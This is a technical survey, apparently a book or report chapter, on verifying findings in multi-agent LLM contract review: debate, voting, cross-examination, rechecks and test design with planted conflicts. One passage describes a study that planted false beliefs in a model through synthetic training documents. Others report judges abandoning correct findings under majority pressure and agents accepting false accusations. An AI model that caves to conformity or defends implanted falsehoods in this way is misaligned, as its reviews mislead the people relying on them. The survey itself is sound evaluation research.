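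However, simple arithmetic distorts the Qwen average, because the vote scored 99% on it and that debate design 76%. On the other six benchmarks, their averages were nearly equal, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. Debate did slightly better than the vote on medical questions when the agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist (up to 84.2% against 82.4%). On school mathematics, voting still did better when the agents had different personas.

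To test their explanation, Choi and colleagues biased the debate towards correct answers by fixing the answer of any agent that got the question right. Average accuracy rose above 82%. This method is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answers, but it shows that ordinary debate lacks a bias towards correct answers. In a contract review, the quoted text can supply some of that bias.

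### One round of debate removes the disagreement

Even if debate leaves accuracy unchanged, it may damage the signals that the system uses to decide what to recheck, such as close votes and conflicting findings. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured what happens to these signals during debate.

Seven judges, each a model from a different provider, decided whether each of 600 programs was correct. Running each program against a full set of tests gave the true answer. In round 0, the judges worked separately. In each of three later rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. The verdicts were anonymous and in random order.

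Shu could follow 291 of the programs through every round:

| Round | Unanimous | 4–3 votes | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate) | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

The gain in accuracy was two programs, which could be chance. Almost all of the change in unanimity came in round 1. Among the judges who changed their verdicts in that round and had not seen a tie, 96.3% moved to the side most of their peers had taken. This fits an earlier result Shu cites from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), where majority pressure suppressed independent correction in logic puzzles.

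Before the debate, the panel misjudged 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented in 16 of those cases. After round 3, it misjudged 22, all unanimously. A person who reviewed only the split votes would have seen two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

However, the lost signal was fairly weak, because about 60% of the 291 programs had a split vote in round 0. Reviewing those programs would have found 67% of the errors. The closest votes were more informative. Across all 600 programs, the majority was right in 65.3% of 4–3 votes and 85.5% of all other votes.

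Shu also tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel, by running a fifth of the tests on each candidate program and replacing one judge's vote with the pass or fail result. Replacing one of seven votes can change the verdict only when the vote is 4–3, so few verdicts could change even before the debate. Replacing each judge's vote in turn gave 2,037 substitutions per round. Before the debate, eight of them changed the verdict, all for the better but on only two programs, and after round 1 none changed it.

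### Why the judges converged

The new agreement might have some value if good arguments had persuaded the judges. To test whether they had, Shu repeated round 1 with different information and compared the results on 280 programs. At the start, 43.2% of these programs had a unanimous verdict.

| What the judges saw | Unanimous afterwards | Share of the rise under full debate |
|---|---|---|
| A request to look again, with no peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
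| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| The peers' real verdicts, no reasons | about 90% | 91.5% |
| The peers' real verdicts and reasons | about 94% | 100% |

Asking the judges to take a careful second look produced most of the convergence. Showing them the real verdicts increased it further, and adding the reasons increased it by only another 4.3 percentage points. That last gain may not be due to persuasion, since the prompts with reasons were also longer. When judges were shown random verdicts, which carried no information about the programs, 89.5% of those that changed their verdicts moved towards the random majority. In one case of full debate, a judge that had correctly found a bug dropped its finding because most of the other reviewers had approved the program.

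The figures describe the easier programs, because Shu had to drop a program as soon as any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, and this happened mostly on contested programs. Of the 277 programs dropped in round 1, 31.1% had split 4–3 at the start, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The panel had been right on 70.8% of the dropped programs, compared with 92.0% of the others. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but this result again covers only about half of the programs. Nobody knows how debate would have gone on the hardest ones. If an agent repeatedly fails to give a readable answer on a clause, the clause may deserve a person's attention.

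The study covers one form of debate, mostly on code, with fairly small judge models. A smaller run on 141 mathematics problems gave a similar result. After one round of debate, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

For contract review, the system should store each agent's original finding with its quotation, compare the findings and order any recheck before an agent sees another agent's answer. The second look alone removed a lot of disagreement, so if every specialist agent double-checks its findings before filing them, the lead agent may receive fewer conflicts without receiving fewer errors. Agents can still double-check if the system keeps the first version. If agents agree after a debate, the system should not count that as several independent confirmations.

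### What a debate's record can reveal

Debate doesn't always end in agreement. He, Qiao and colleagues (*Minority Sentinel*, 2026) ran three models from different companies through two rounds of debate on 1,754 benchmark questions, and 686 of the debates ended in a 2–1 split. Part of the reason may be that the agents had different roles, including an auditor told to resist conformity. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of the splits, about one in four.

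Always siding with the dissenter would therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but siding with it only in the quarter of cases where it is right would raise accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier to identify those cases. It uses 22 features of the debate's record, such as how much support each side's reasoning received, whether the dissenter kept its position and whether it brought new arguments. Eight come from GPT-4o, which grades the reasoning without knowing the right answer. The classifier estimates the chance that the dissenter is right and overturns the majority only if that chance is above a threshold.

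| Who decides when to overturn | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Share right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Always the dissenter | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 points |

The model arbiter recovered more correct answers than the classifier, but it replaced even more correct answers with wrong ones. Any lead agent that reads a long argument between two specialists and then picks a winner risks doing the same.

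The classifier's advantage is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they report the gain. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was at most 1.08 points. The study shows that the record of a debate contains useful information, but because the baseline is the vote after the debate, it doesn't show whether the debate was worth holding. To copy the method, a law firm would need several hundred past disagreements with known answers.

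### Debating only when an agent is unsure

Yoa and colleagues designed their system, LASE, to avoid debate where it can't help. One leading agent first answers alone. If the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer indicate high confidence, the process stops there. Otherwise, one other agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If confidence is still low, a supporting agent and then an expert can contribute, always one at a time.

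They compared LASE with a single agent, a vote over seven answers and a debate among three agents. On 500 competition mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the results were:

| Method | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote over seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Vote over five runs of LASE | 88.0% | 5,400 |

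The vote over seven answers and the vote over five runs of LASE use nearly the same amount of compute, so this is one of the few fair comparisons in this literature. They differ by eight problems out of 500, which is at most weak evidence of a real difference. The evidence that LASE saves tokens is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

The weakness of this design is that it leaves confident mistakes unchallenged. In tests on the same problems with two models, answers in the most confident group were right 85.5% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong and would never have been challenged. For example, an agent that has not seen Amendment 1 has nothing to lower its confidence in the 100% cap.

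### A debate about real contract clauses

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) comes closest to this task. It used commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 types of clause, such as liability caps and non-compete terms. A model had to identify which types each contract contained and extract their content.

In the debate, a Skeptic challenges the extraction and a Supporter may defend it only with word-for-word quotations. The Skeptic's questions depend on the kind of claim. For a number, it asks whether the figure is in the contract or is just a typical value. For a duty, it asks whether the extraction keeps the contract's "shall" or "may" and includes all the exceptions. If the model extracted the wrong clause, another agent redoes the extraction. An Arbiter settles deadlocks, a Verifier searches the contract independently, and a Judge makes the final decision. The Judge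 can add a clause only if the Verifier confirms it and the debate supports it, and can't delete one that the Verifier has found.

On 120 contracts, with a small open model in every role, the debate cut the number of invented clauses from 524 to 287. The share of genuine clauses the system missed fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%. But the number of errors in the content of genuine clauses barely changed, from 642 to 641. By the study's strict standard, about half of the correctly located clauses still contained an error, such as a missing condition.

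The second result matters more for conflicts between findings, since both the 100% liability cap and the 30 days' notice without its condition concern clauses that exist. The debate helped agents notice that a clause was absent, but not that they had misstated one. Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that the Skeptic shares the assumptions of the agent it questions, since both run on the same model.

The only baseline was a single extraction by the same model, with no vote, simple recheck or ordinary debate for comparison. The paper's abstract says the tailored design outperforms generic debate, but its limitations section lists that comparison as future work. The Verifier, which reads the contract independently, is close to a targeted recheck and may account for much of the improvement. All the figures come from one run, graded by one model.

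### Making the critic cite evidence

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses a smaller debate to review computer code. One agent writes the code, a reviewer comments on it, and a critic examines the review. The reviewer and critic argue for up to five rounds, and no agent may change the code until they have settled on a review. The writer then edits the code.

On 105 programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this design solved 87%. A single agent with no reviewer solved 77%, as did adding one reviewer, and adding two independent reviewers solved 75%. A five-agent design with three reviewers that never communicate with each other solved 82%, despite using two more agents than the design that solved 87%.

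The same method came last on a different task, in which Qiu and Gill measured how well each system's comments on 100 real code changes matched those of human reviewers. Their method had an F1 score of 0.457, while a single reviewer scored 0.495. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. In another, the critic accepted all of the reviewer's vague concerns and added one of its own.

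Qiu and Gill kept the same two agents and changed the rules of argument. The critic now had to choose one of three responses:

- It agrees with the review.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts the reviewer's point.
- It has a concern but can't cite code against the point.

In the third case, the reviewer must find code that settles the point, then keep or drop it accordingly. The score rose to 0.533, the best of the methods tested. Because the new rules came from studying failures on this benchmark, part of the improvement may not carry over to other code. The idea still suits contracts well, because a dispute over a clause should also be settled by quoting the text rather than by which agent sounded more confident.

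On 500 real software issues, the method fixed 75.2% and the single coding agent fixed 71.6%, but the method used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Qiu and Gill did not test how well the single agent would do with the same number of tokens, for instance by making four attempts and choosing among them. The argument between agents also made some fixes worse. In one task, the reviewer asked about a situation the request did not cover, the critic did not reject the question, and the resulting extra changes made a correct fix fail its tests.

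### What the comparisons cover

| Study | Baseline | Equal cost? | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Vote by the same agents before debate | No, debate cost more | Benchmark questions |
| He and colleagues | Vote after the same debate, and a model arbiter | No, the classifier needs extra grading and training data | Benchmark questions |
| Yoa and colleagues | Single agent, vote and ordinary debate | Nearly, in one comparison | Mathematics and general knowledge |
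| Yadav and Gurugubelli | One extraction by the same model | No, debate cost more | Contract clauses |
| Qiu and Gill | Single agent and other review designs | No, their method cost more than the single agent | Computer code |

None of these studies compares debate with a targeted recheck on contract clauses. The preference for rechecks therefore rests on indirect evidence and an argument about what each method provides.

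Debate should work when one agent holds a response that points clearly to the truth. In the liability dispute, that response is the quotation from Amendment 1. A debate passes the quotation around together with the vote count, the other agents' confidence and their mistaken reasons. Shu's judges responded mostly to things other than the reasons. A recheck gives the amendment to a fresh reader without the other agents' votes, confidence or reasons. It also takes fewer calls, usually one, or three for an important clause, while five agents that answer once and debate for two rounds make 15.

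Someone has to choose the passages for a recheck in advance, so it may miss an exception that the program never collected but that a challenger in a debate might think of. The recheck request partly addresses this by letting the reviewer name any further passage it needs.

Debate looks most useful where no passage settles the question. If a clause let the schedules prevail "on prices", the parties could reasonably disagree about whether a payment period is a matter of price. Two agents could each argue for one reading, quoting the contract for every point. The system would not ask them to agree, and would give the lawyer both arguments and the agents' original findings.

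## Cross-examining an agent about its own finding

Cross-examination can check a finding that only one agent has reported, whereas comparing findings requires two agents to have reported on the same matter. One model, the examiner, questions another about its claim and looks for answers that contradict the claim. The premise is that a model that gets one fact wrong often gets related facts right, so enough related questions should bring out a contradiction.

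If an agent contradicts itself about a single passage, at least one of its answers is wrong. Conflicting answers can both match the text if they come from different passages, whether two agents read those passages or one agent read both. For example, an agent with both clause 7.2 and Schedule B of the supply contract might answer 30 days to one question and 45 to another.

### The original experiment

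Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, took the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer questions a witness to draw out contradictory statements. Their examination has three stages:

1. Setup: the examiner receives the claim and writes its opening questions. The other model, the examinee, answers them one at a time.
2. Follow-up: the examiner reads the answers and may ask more questions, for at most five turns.
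3. Verdict: the examiner calls the claim correct or incorrect. Any other reply counts as a rejection, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations.

In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim. The examiner and examinee can be the same model with different prompts.

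Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: LAMA and PopQA (facts about people, places and works), TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (questions from real users). The models answered without any documents. The table shows the results with GPT-3 in both roles. The first figure is precision, the percentage of rejected claims that were wrong, and the second is recall, the percentage of wrong claims that the method rejected.

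| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 74.8 / 17.9 | 80.3 / 19.8 | 74.9 / 20.7 | 74.6 / 22.7 |
| Rejecting answers with low probability | 38.6 / 85.8 | 39.6 / 84.4 | 56.2 / 72.7 | 60.8 / 69.7 |
| Giving examples of when to answer "Don't know" | 71.5 / 46.3 | 70.6 / 49.7 | 70.0 / 57.6 | 76.9 / 37.7 |
| One cross-examination | 78.8 / 69.9 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 70.5 / 66.6 | 75.5 / 69.1 |
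| Majority of three cross-examinations | 80.7 / 77.9 | 83.1 / 72.1 | 79.3 / 76.8 | 82.2 / 71.4 |

A single cross-examination caught about two thirds of the model's errors, while asking the model if it was sure caught about a fifth, with similar precision. With ChatGPT as both examiner and examinee, cross-examination reached an F1 score of up to 85.4 on PopQA, and no simpler method exceeded 65.2. Specific questions therefore worked better than a general request to reconsider, but the models date from 2022 and 2023, so these results don't establish how many errors a current agent would reveal.

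The precision would also fall in a contract review, where errors should be rarer. GPT-3 got about 20% of the LAMA claims wrong, and a majority vote over three examinations wrongly rejected about 5% of the correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 contract findings were wrong, the same rates would mean rejecting about 39 of the wrong findings and 45 of the correct ones.

Follow-up questions may matter less than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They report that removing the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 score on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 comes from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. The three examinations differ only in their follow-up questions, so the version without follow-ups was probably a single examination too. In that case, follow-ups added between 0.2 and 3.9 points on the four benchmarks, and most of the reported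 drop came from removing the majority vote.

In a review of 96 examinations, many of the examiners' questions only rephrased the claim. Others tested something that must be true if the claim is true, such as whether a supposed film director is known for directing any films. Questions of the second kind appeared in 70% of GPT-3's correct detections and 87.5% of ChatGPT's.

In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler, related method on newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their system, ConFactCheck, picks out the names and numbers in a text, writes a question about each, and compares the model's new answers with the text. For example, if a text says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, but the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022 when asked for the years, the system flags the dates. A second step flags facts that the model repeats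 with low confidence.

ConFactCheck used about 3.8 model calls per answer and was roughly as accurate as SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that samples 20 further answers. It scored 0.66 to 0.86 on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Random guessing scores about as high as the share of false answers, so these scores are less impressive than they look. That share was 46% to 69% for another family of models in the same paper.

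### Turning an explanation into questions

An examiner that writes its own questions may ask vague ones. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds questions from the agent's explanation. It takes a multiple-choice question and the model's answer and explanation, then breaks the question and the explanation into triples of subject, predicate and object. From "clause 9 caps liability at 100% of annual fees, and clause 9 is in force", it might extract (clause 9, caps liability at, 100% of annual fees) and (clause 9, is, in force).

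The system then looks for four patterns, in this order of priority:

- Path: the object of a triple from the question is the subject of a triple from the explanation, so the two form a chain of reasoning.
- Branch: a triple from the question and one from the explanation have the same subject.
- Explanation statement: a single triple from the explanation mentions one of the answer options.
- Question statement: a single triple from the question does so.

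A language model turns each chosen pattern into a yes-or-no question, and the system records the answer that would be consistent with the explanation. Finally, the system compares this expected answer with the model's reply and counts any mismatch as an inconsistency.

Villa and colleagues tested the questions on 20 explanations by one model, Flan-UL2. Three people rated each question from 0 to 4. A question earned the top score if it was a clear yes-or-no question that could reveal a contradiction and had the right expected answer. The best version of Cross-Examiner and the best version that relied on a language model alone both used Llama 3:

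| | Cross-Examiner | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions requested per explanation | 2 | 3 |
| Top score | 45.0% | 38.3% |
| No usable output | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| Lower scores | 25.0% | 55.0% |

Cross-Examiner's main advantage is that it produced fewer bad questions, which are harder for a program to discard than empty results. The percentages correspond to 18 top-scored questions from Cross-Examiner and 23 from the language model alone, which had more attempts. With so few explanations, the difference in quality could be partly chance.

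The ratings also don't measure whether the questions caught any errors. The expected answers can be unreliable too. In one example from the paper, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for an auction, another hands out flyers, and the model has to say who is giving. Its explanation names the first guest, but its answer names the second. From these, Cross-Examiner produced one question about whether donating items implies giving items, with "yes" as the expected answer, and another about whether donating items is giving, with "no". Villa and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot detect when an explanation and an answer disagree. They also warn that a consistent explanation might not describe how the model reached its answer.

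### An examination about the liability cap

In the supply contract, the agent that reported a liability cap of 100% had not read Amendment 1. Suppose that it received only the main body, whose first page lists the documents that make up the contract. The examiner knows the finding and its explanation but doesn't know what the amendment says. A short examination might go as follows:

| Question | Answer if the finding is well supported | Agent's answer |
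|---|---|---|
| 1. Does clause 9 set the cap at 100% of annual fees? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is clause 9 in force as originally written? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Does the contract include any amendments? | Either | Yes, the first page lists Amendment 1 |
| 4. Have you read every amendment on that list? | Yes | No, only the main body |
| 5. Can you rule out that Amendment 1 changes clause 9? | Yes | No |

The agent's second and fifth answers conflict, because it cannot state that clause 9 is in force as written and also admit that an unread amendment may have changed it. The examiner should reject the finding as unsupported. Rephrasing the claim, as in the first question, would not have revealed the problem, because the agent read clause 9 correctly.

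The examination does not reveal the current cap, so someone still has to read the amendment to learn that it is 150%. In this case, the system's log of opened files would also have exposed the gap without any extra work.

Questions help more if the agent opened the amendment but overlooked its effect. Asking whether any document it opened replaces clause 9 could lead it to reread the right passage.

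### A wrong reading that passes

Now suppose the agent did read Amendment 1 but took the new cap to apply only to equipment ordered after the amendment, although the text contains no such limit. When the examiner questions it, the agent says that it has read every amendment, that Amendment 1 changes the cap only for later orders, and that the cap for the existing equipment is 100%, under clause 9. The answers are consistent with each other, so the finding passes, even though the cap is 150% for all the equipment.

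Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness. In about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question wrongly. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, rather than six, and repeated the error when asked for the number. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may have learned a set of wrong facts that agree with one another.

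These errors do not seem to become rarer as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions repeatedly and distinguished errors that the model repeated in all 15 further samples from errors that varied. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a method that detects errors by comparing samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

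Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, likewise found that methods for detecting false output mostly measure consistency, not correctness. In a medical example, one model chose tetracycline for a pregnant patient regardless of the order of the options, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. Measuring the model's uncertainty would not expose such an error, so they suggest checking the claim against outside sources.

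Unlike those studies, which repeated or rearranged questions, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested models by arguing with them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false fact, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Claude 4 Sonnet then spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the fact was false. The trained models usually continued to defend the fact, and often argued back, except when it was blatantly false, such as a wrong law of gravity. In a separate test, longer reasoning barely helped Qwen3-32B reject false facts.

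A misreading of a contract should be easier to correct than a false fact learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues put the false fact only in the prompt, the models often gave it up under questioning. But those models had learned the true fact in training and could fall back on it. An agent has no background knowledge of what Amendment 1 says, so only the text in its context can contradict its misreading. If that text is incomplete, or the agent misunderstands it the same way each time, the agent may answer further questions consistently and still be wrong.

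Having the full text does not prevent this. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), whose paper is also titled *Confidently Wrong* but is not the study of financial answers mentioned earlier, gave Claude Opus 4.6 an invented statute with nested exceptions. The model got 7 of 68 cases wrong. When each of those seven was run ten more times, it was wrong every time. Most of these failures had disappeared by April 2026, a month later, under the same model name. The researchers' company also develops a rule engine that competes with language models. Still, the result shows that an agent can misapply a rule in the same way every time, even when it has the whole rule in view.

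### Questioning the agent or rereading the source

The two methods differ in what they need:

| | Cross-examination | Targeted recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the document | The examiner needs none | The reviewer needs the passages that bear on the question |
| Number of calls | About ten in *LM vs LM*, or thirty for a vote of three | Usually one, or three for an important clause |
| Risk of leading questions | Present in every question | Confined mainly to one request, which the builder can standardise |
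| When all agents agree | Can expose weak support, but passes consistent errors | Can find the error if the reviewer has the right text and reads it correctly |

An examiner can cross-examine an agent without having the source document. This is an advantage for general-knowledge questions, where no single source holds the answer. It matters much less in a contract review, where the source is on file, but it may still help when the agent can read a confidential schedule that the examiner can't.

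Cross-examination takes an average of six to seven questions, each asked in a separate call, plus the examiner's own calls. Sending the questions together would take fewer calls, but the agent could then adjust its answers to one another. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) instead saves calls on clear cases. It first compares several answers from one model and asks a second model only when their consistency falls in a middle range. As with the debate system LASE, errors that the first model repeats every time would go unchallenged.

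A second model is most useful for those errors. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time, Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6%. This is more encouraging than the measurements of shared errors in earlier sections, but Llama-3.1-70B is much larger, and the figure excludes errors it made only some of the time.

Leading questions can cause errors in both directions. An agent may answer "yes" to "Didn't Amendment 1 raise the cap to 150%?" without evidence, because agents often accept false accusations. *Who Flips?* (2026) tests this risk by showing models an argument for a wrong option after they have answered correctly. Even a hint aimed at a real weakness can lower accuracy. When Simpson and colleagues prompted the model to consider each exemption independently, the number of applicants it wrongly rejected fell from 7 to 4, but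 it wrongly accepted 20 others, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

Neutral wording reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because several questions about one amendment still suggest that it contains a mistake. An agent that tends to agree will also pass too easily if every expected answer is "yes". The examiner should therefore include some questions whose correct answer is "no" if the finding is sound.

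Asking questions of both the document and the finding combines the two methods. *Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) does this for summaries, translations and clinical notes. A model writes yes-or-no questions from the source, all with "yes" as the correct answer, then tries to answer them using only the generated text. A "no" points to a contradiction, and an "I don't know" points to an omission. The model then writes questions from the generated text and tries to answer them from the source. In this direction, an "I don't know" suggests invented content.

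The framework caught 65.7% of the factual errors that people had labelled in a set of news summaries. It caught 86.2% of errors in names and other entities but only 34.1% of errors about what a pronoun or similar phrase refers to. Ten questions per document gave much steadier scores than three or five, and twenty added little. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model.

For the supply contract, a question from Amendment 1 would be "Is the supplier's total liability capped at 150% of annual fees?" The finding of 100% implies "no", which exposes the misreading even if the agent would defend it consistently. A question from clause 16.2 would be "Does the 30-day notice period apply only if the customer has not paid?" The second termination finding doesn't contain the answer, which shows that it omits the condition. This works only if the questions come from the right passages, and selecting those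 passages is already much of the work of a recheck.

Cross-examination is therefore most useful for findings that no other agent has covered and the system has not already selected for a recheck. If the agent contradicts itself, the system should order a recheck of the finding against the text. If the agent's answers are consistent, the finding should stay in the pool for random checks, and the system should not cancel any recheck it has already ordered.

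## Testing whether the system works

Before lawyers rely on the system, the builder needs to know how many conflicts it misses and how many false alarms it raises. The builder can't count the misses on ordinary contracts, because nobody knows how many conflicts those contain. Builders usually solve this by planting conflicts in real contracts, running the system and seeing which ones it finds.

### Building the test documents

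Each of the four kinds of conflict needs its own method of planting:

- Source contradiction: change a value in one of two matching passages, for example from 30 to 45 days in Schedule B.
- Incompatible requirements: add a duty that clashes with an existing one. Some of these clashes should arise only in unusual situations, like the fault at midnight.
- Apparent conflict: add a rule that seems to clash with another, and put the exception that reconciles them several pages away.
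- Misreading: leave the contract alone and damage a finding instead. The tester can withhold Amendment 1 from one agent, or replace the reported cap with the old one.

The test also needs contracts with nothing planted in them, ideally the same contracts before the changes. Fukui had agents review separate sections of each document and also ran a clean version of it. Under this arrangement, Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning missed the fewest planted contradictions, but the clean versions showed that it also had the highest false-alarm rate, at 9.4%.

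Someone also has to check the answer key. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of hardware code, using 120 designs that each had a correct and a faulty version. Six of the "faulty" versions actually worked and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs the models had apparently missed. For a contract, a person should confirm that each planted conflict is real and that no other clause resolves it.

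### Scoring each stage

A builder can't tell what to fix from a single score for the final report. The invented figures below show what happens to 100 planted source contradictions and incompatible requirements as they pass through the system.

| Stage | Conflicts that pass | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read both passages | 96 | 4 |
| Agents report both passages | 72 | 24 |
| The system flags the pair | 65 | 7 |
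| The system identifies the kind of conflict | 52 | 13 |
| The recheck or referral is correct | 47 | 5 |
| The final report is correct | 45 | 2 |

The first two rows apply the idea behind Pair Recall, the measure from the due-diligence study. In this example, a perfect recheck would save at most five more conflicts, while better reporting could save up to 24. For planted misreadings, the count starts at the third row because the tester supplies or causes the wrong finding.

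Apparent conflicts need different scoring from real ones. The system is correct to flag the two termination findings as a candidate conflict, but if it then reports them to a lawyer as a contradiction, that counts as a false alarm.

Conflicts can also be lost at the late stages. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers. It found 27% of planted errors, more than any system it was compared with, but some of the errors counted as missed were in its review log and not in its final review. In a pilot for *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions in privacy policies, a panel of three models dismissed 57 of 71 flagged pairs. A human reviewer had called 45 of the 71 genuine, so the panel dismissed at least 31 of those. The only human reviewer may have been too generous, but a builder who saw only the panel's output would not know that the dismissals were in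 doubt.

The tester should also run each stage alone with correct input. If the recheck receives 50 known pairs directly, its score no longer depends on what the earlier stages lost. Sami and colleagues scored the two stages of their policy checker this way. The first stage found 92% to 100% of the contradictions, but only 9% to 36% of the pairs it kept were real contradictions, because it deliberately keeps doubtful pairs.

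A flag should count as correct only if it gives the right reason. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty modules faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) includes a case similar to the liability cap example. When a model had no record of which clauses were current, it named the replaced clause for most faults but rarely said that the clause was no longer in force. A lawyer who received such a flag would check the right clause but look for some other problem with it.

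### Why precision depends on how common conflicts are

Three measures describe a stage that flags items:

share caught: H = conflicts flagged / all conflicts

false-alarm rate: F = clean items flagged / all clean items

precision = conflicts flagged / all items flagged

The first two can carry over from a test to real work if the items are similar. Precision can't, because it also depends on p, the share of items that are defective:

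precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose that a system catches 90% of conflicts and raises false alarms on 3% of clean items. Out of 10,000 items, it would produce these results:

| Share defective | Conflicts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 3,330 | 189 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 270 | 77% |
| 1% | 90 | 297 | 23% |

The system is equally good in all three rows. But when p is 37%, as in Liu's credit memos, a lawyer would find nearly every flag worthwhile, and when p is 1%, more than three-quarters of the flags would be false. For this reason, *CASCADE* (2026), which looks for mismatches between code and its documentation, includes a test set with 71 inconsistent samples and 639 consistent ones. A builder can estimate p by having a person check a random sample of items from the firm's own contracts.

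An item can be a finding, a pair of findings or a whole contract, as long as all the figures use the same unit. Even a false-alarm rate of 3% per pair would produce about 15 false alarms in a contract with 500 compared pairs.

### The cost of each error

Whether to flag more items depends on what the two errors cost. Liu gives the expected cost per item as

E = p(1 − H)w_M + (1 − p)F·w_F

Here w_M is the penalty for a missed conflict and w_F is the penalty for a false alarm, meaning a needless recheck.

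Suppose a strict setting catches 80% of conflicts with 1% false alarms, and a generous setting catches 90% with 3%. If 1% of items are defective, then out of 10,000 items the strict setting misses 20 conflicts and orders 99 needless rechecks. The generous setting misses 10 and orders 297. It is therefore better if avoiding 10 misses is worth 198 needless rechecks, or in general if

w_M / w_F > (ΔF / ΔH) × (1 − p) / p = (0.02 / 0.10) × 99 = 19.8

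where ΔF and ΔH are the differences in false-alarm rate and share caught. If a recheck by an agent costs €0.50, a missed conflict has to cost more than about €10. If every flag takes €60 of a lawyer's time, the figure is about €1,190. A mistake about the liability cap could easily cost more than that, while a mistake about the address for notices might not, so the two subjects can reasonably have different settings. The cost of a needless recheck should also include the chance that it replaces a correct finding with a wrong one.

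By the same calculation, at a defect share of 2%, the extra false alarms from Liu's team of three agents would be worthwhile only if a missed defect were roughly 11 to 38 times as harmful as a false alarm, depending on the model.

### How little 50 conflicts can prove

Suppose the system catches 45 of 50 planted conflicts. The measured share is 90%, but another 50 conflicts would probably give a different result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

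[ĥ + z²/2n ± z√(ĥ(1 − ĥ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where ĥ is the measured share, n is the number of planted conflicts and z is 1.96. It gives these ranges:

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 conflicts caught | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 conflicts caught | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 11 of 12 conflicts of one kind caught | 92% | 65% to 99% |
| 3 false alarms on 100 clean items | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |

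The test's 50 conflicts are too few to distinguish a system that misses one conflict in five from one that misses one in twenty. Dividing them among four kinds leaves about 12 of each, which is enough to reveal a complete failure on one kind but little else.

The uncertainty about false alarms matters even more. If the system catches 90% of conflicts and 1% of items are defective, precision is 48% at a false-alarm rate of 1.0% and about 10% at a rate of 8.5%. Clean items are easy to obtain, so the test should include many hundreds of them. Even if 300 clean items produce no false alarms, the true rate could be about 1%.

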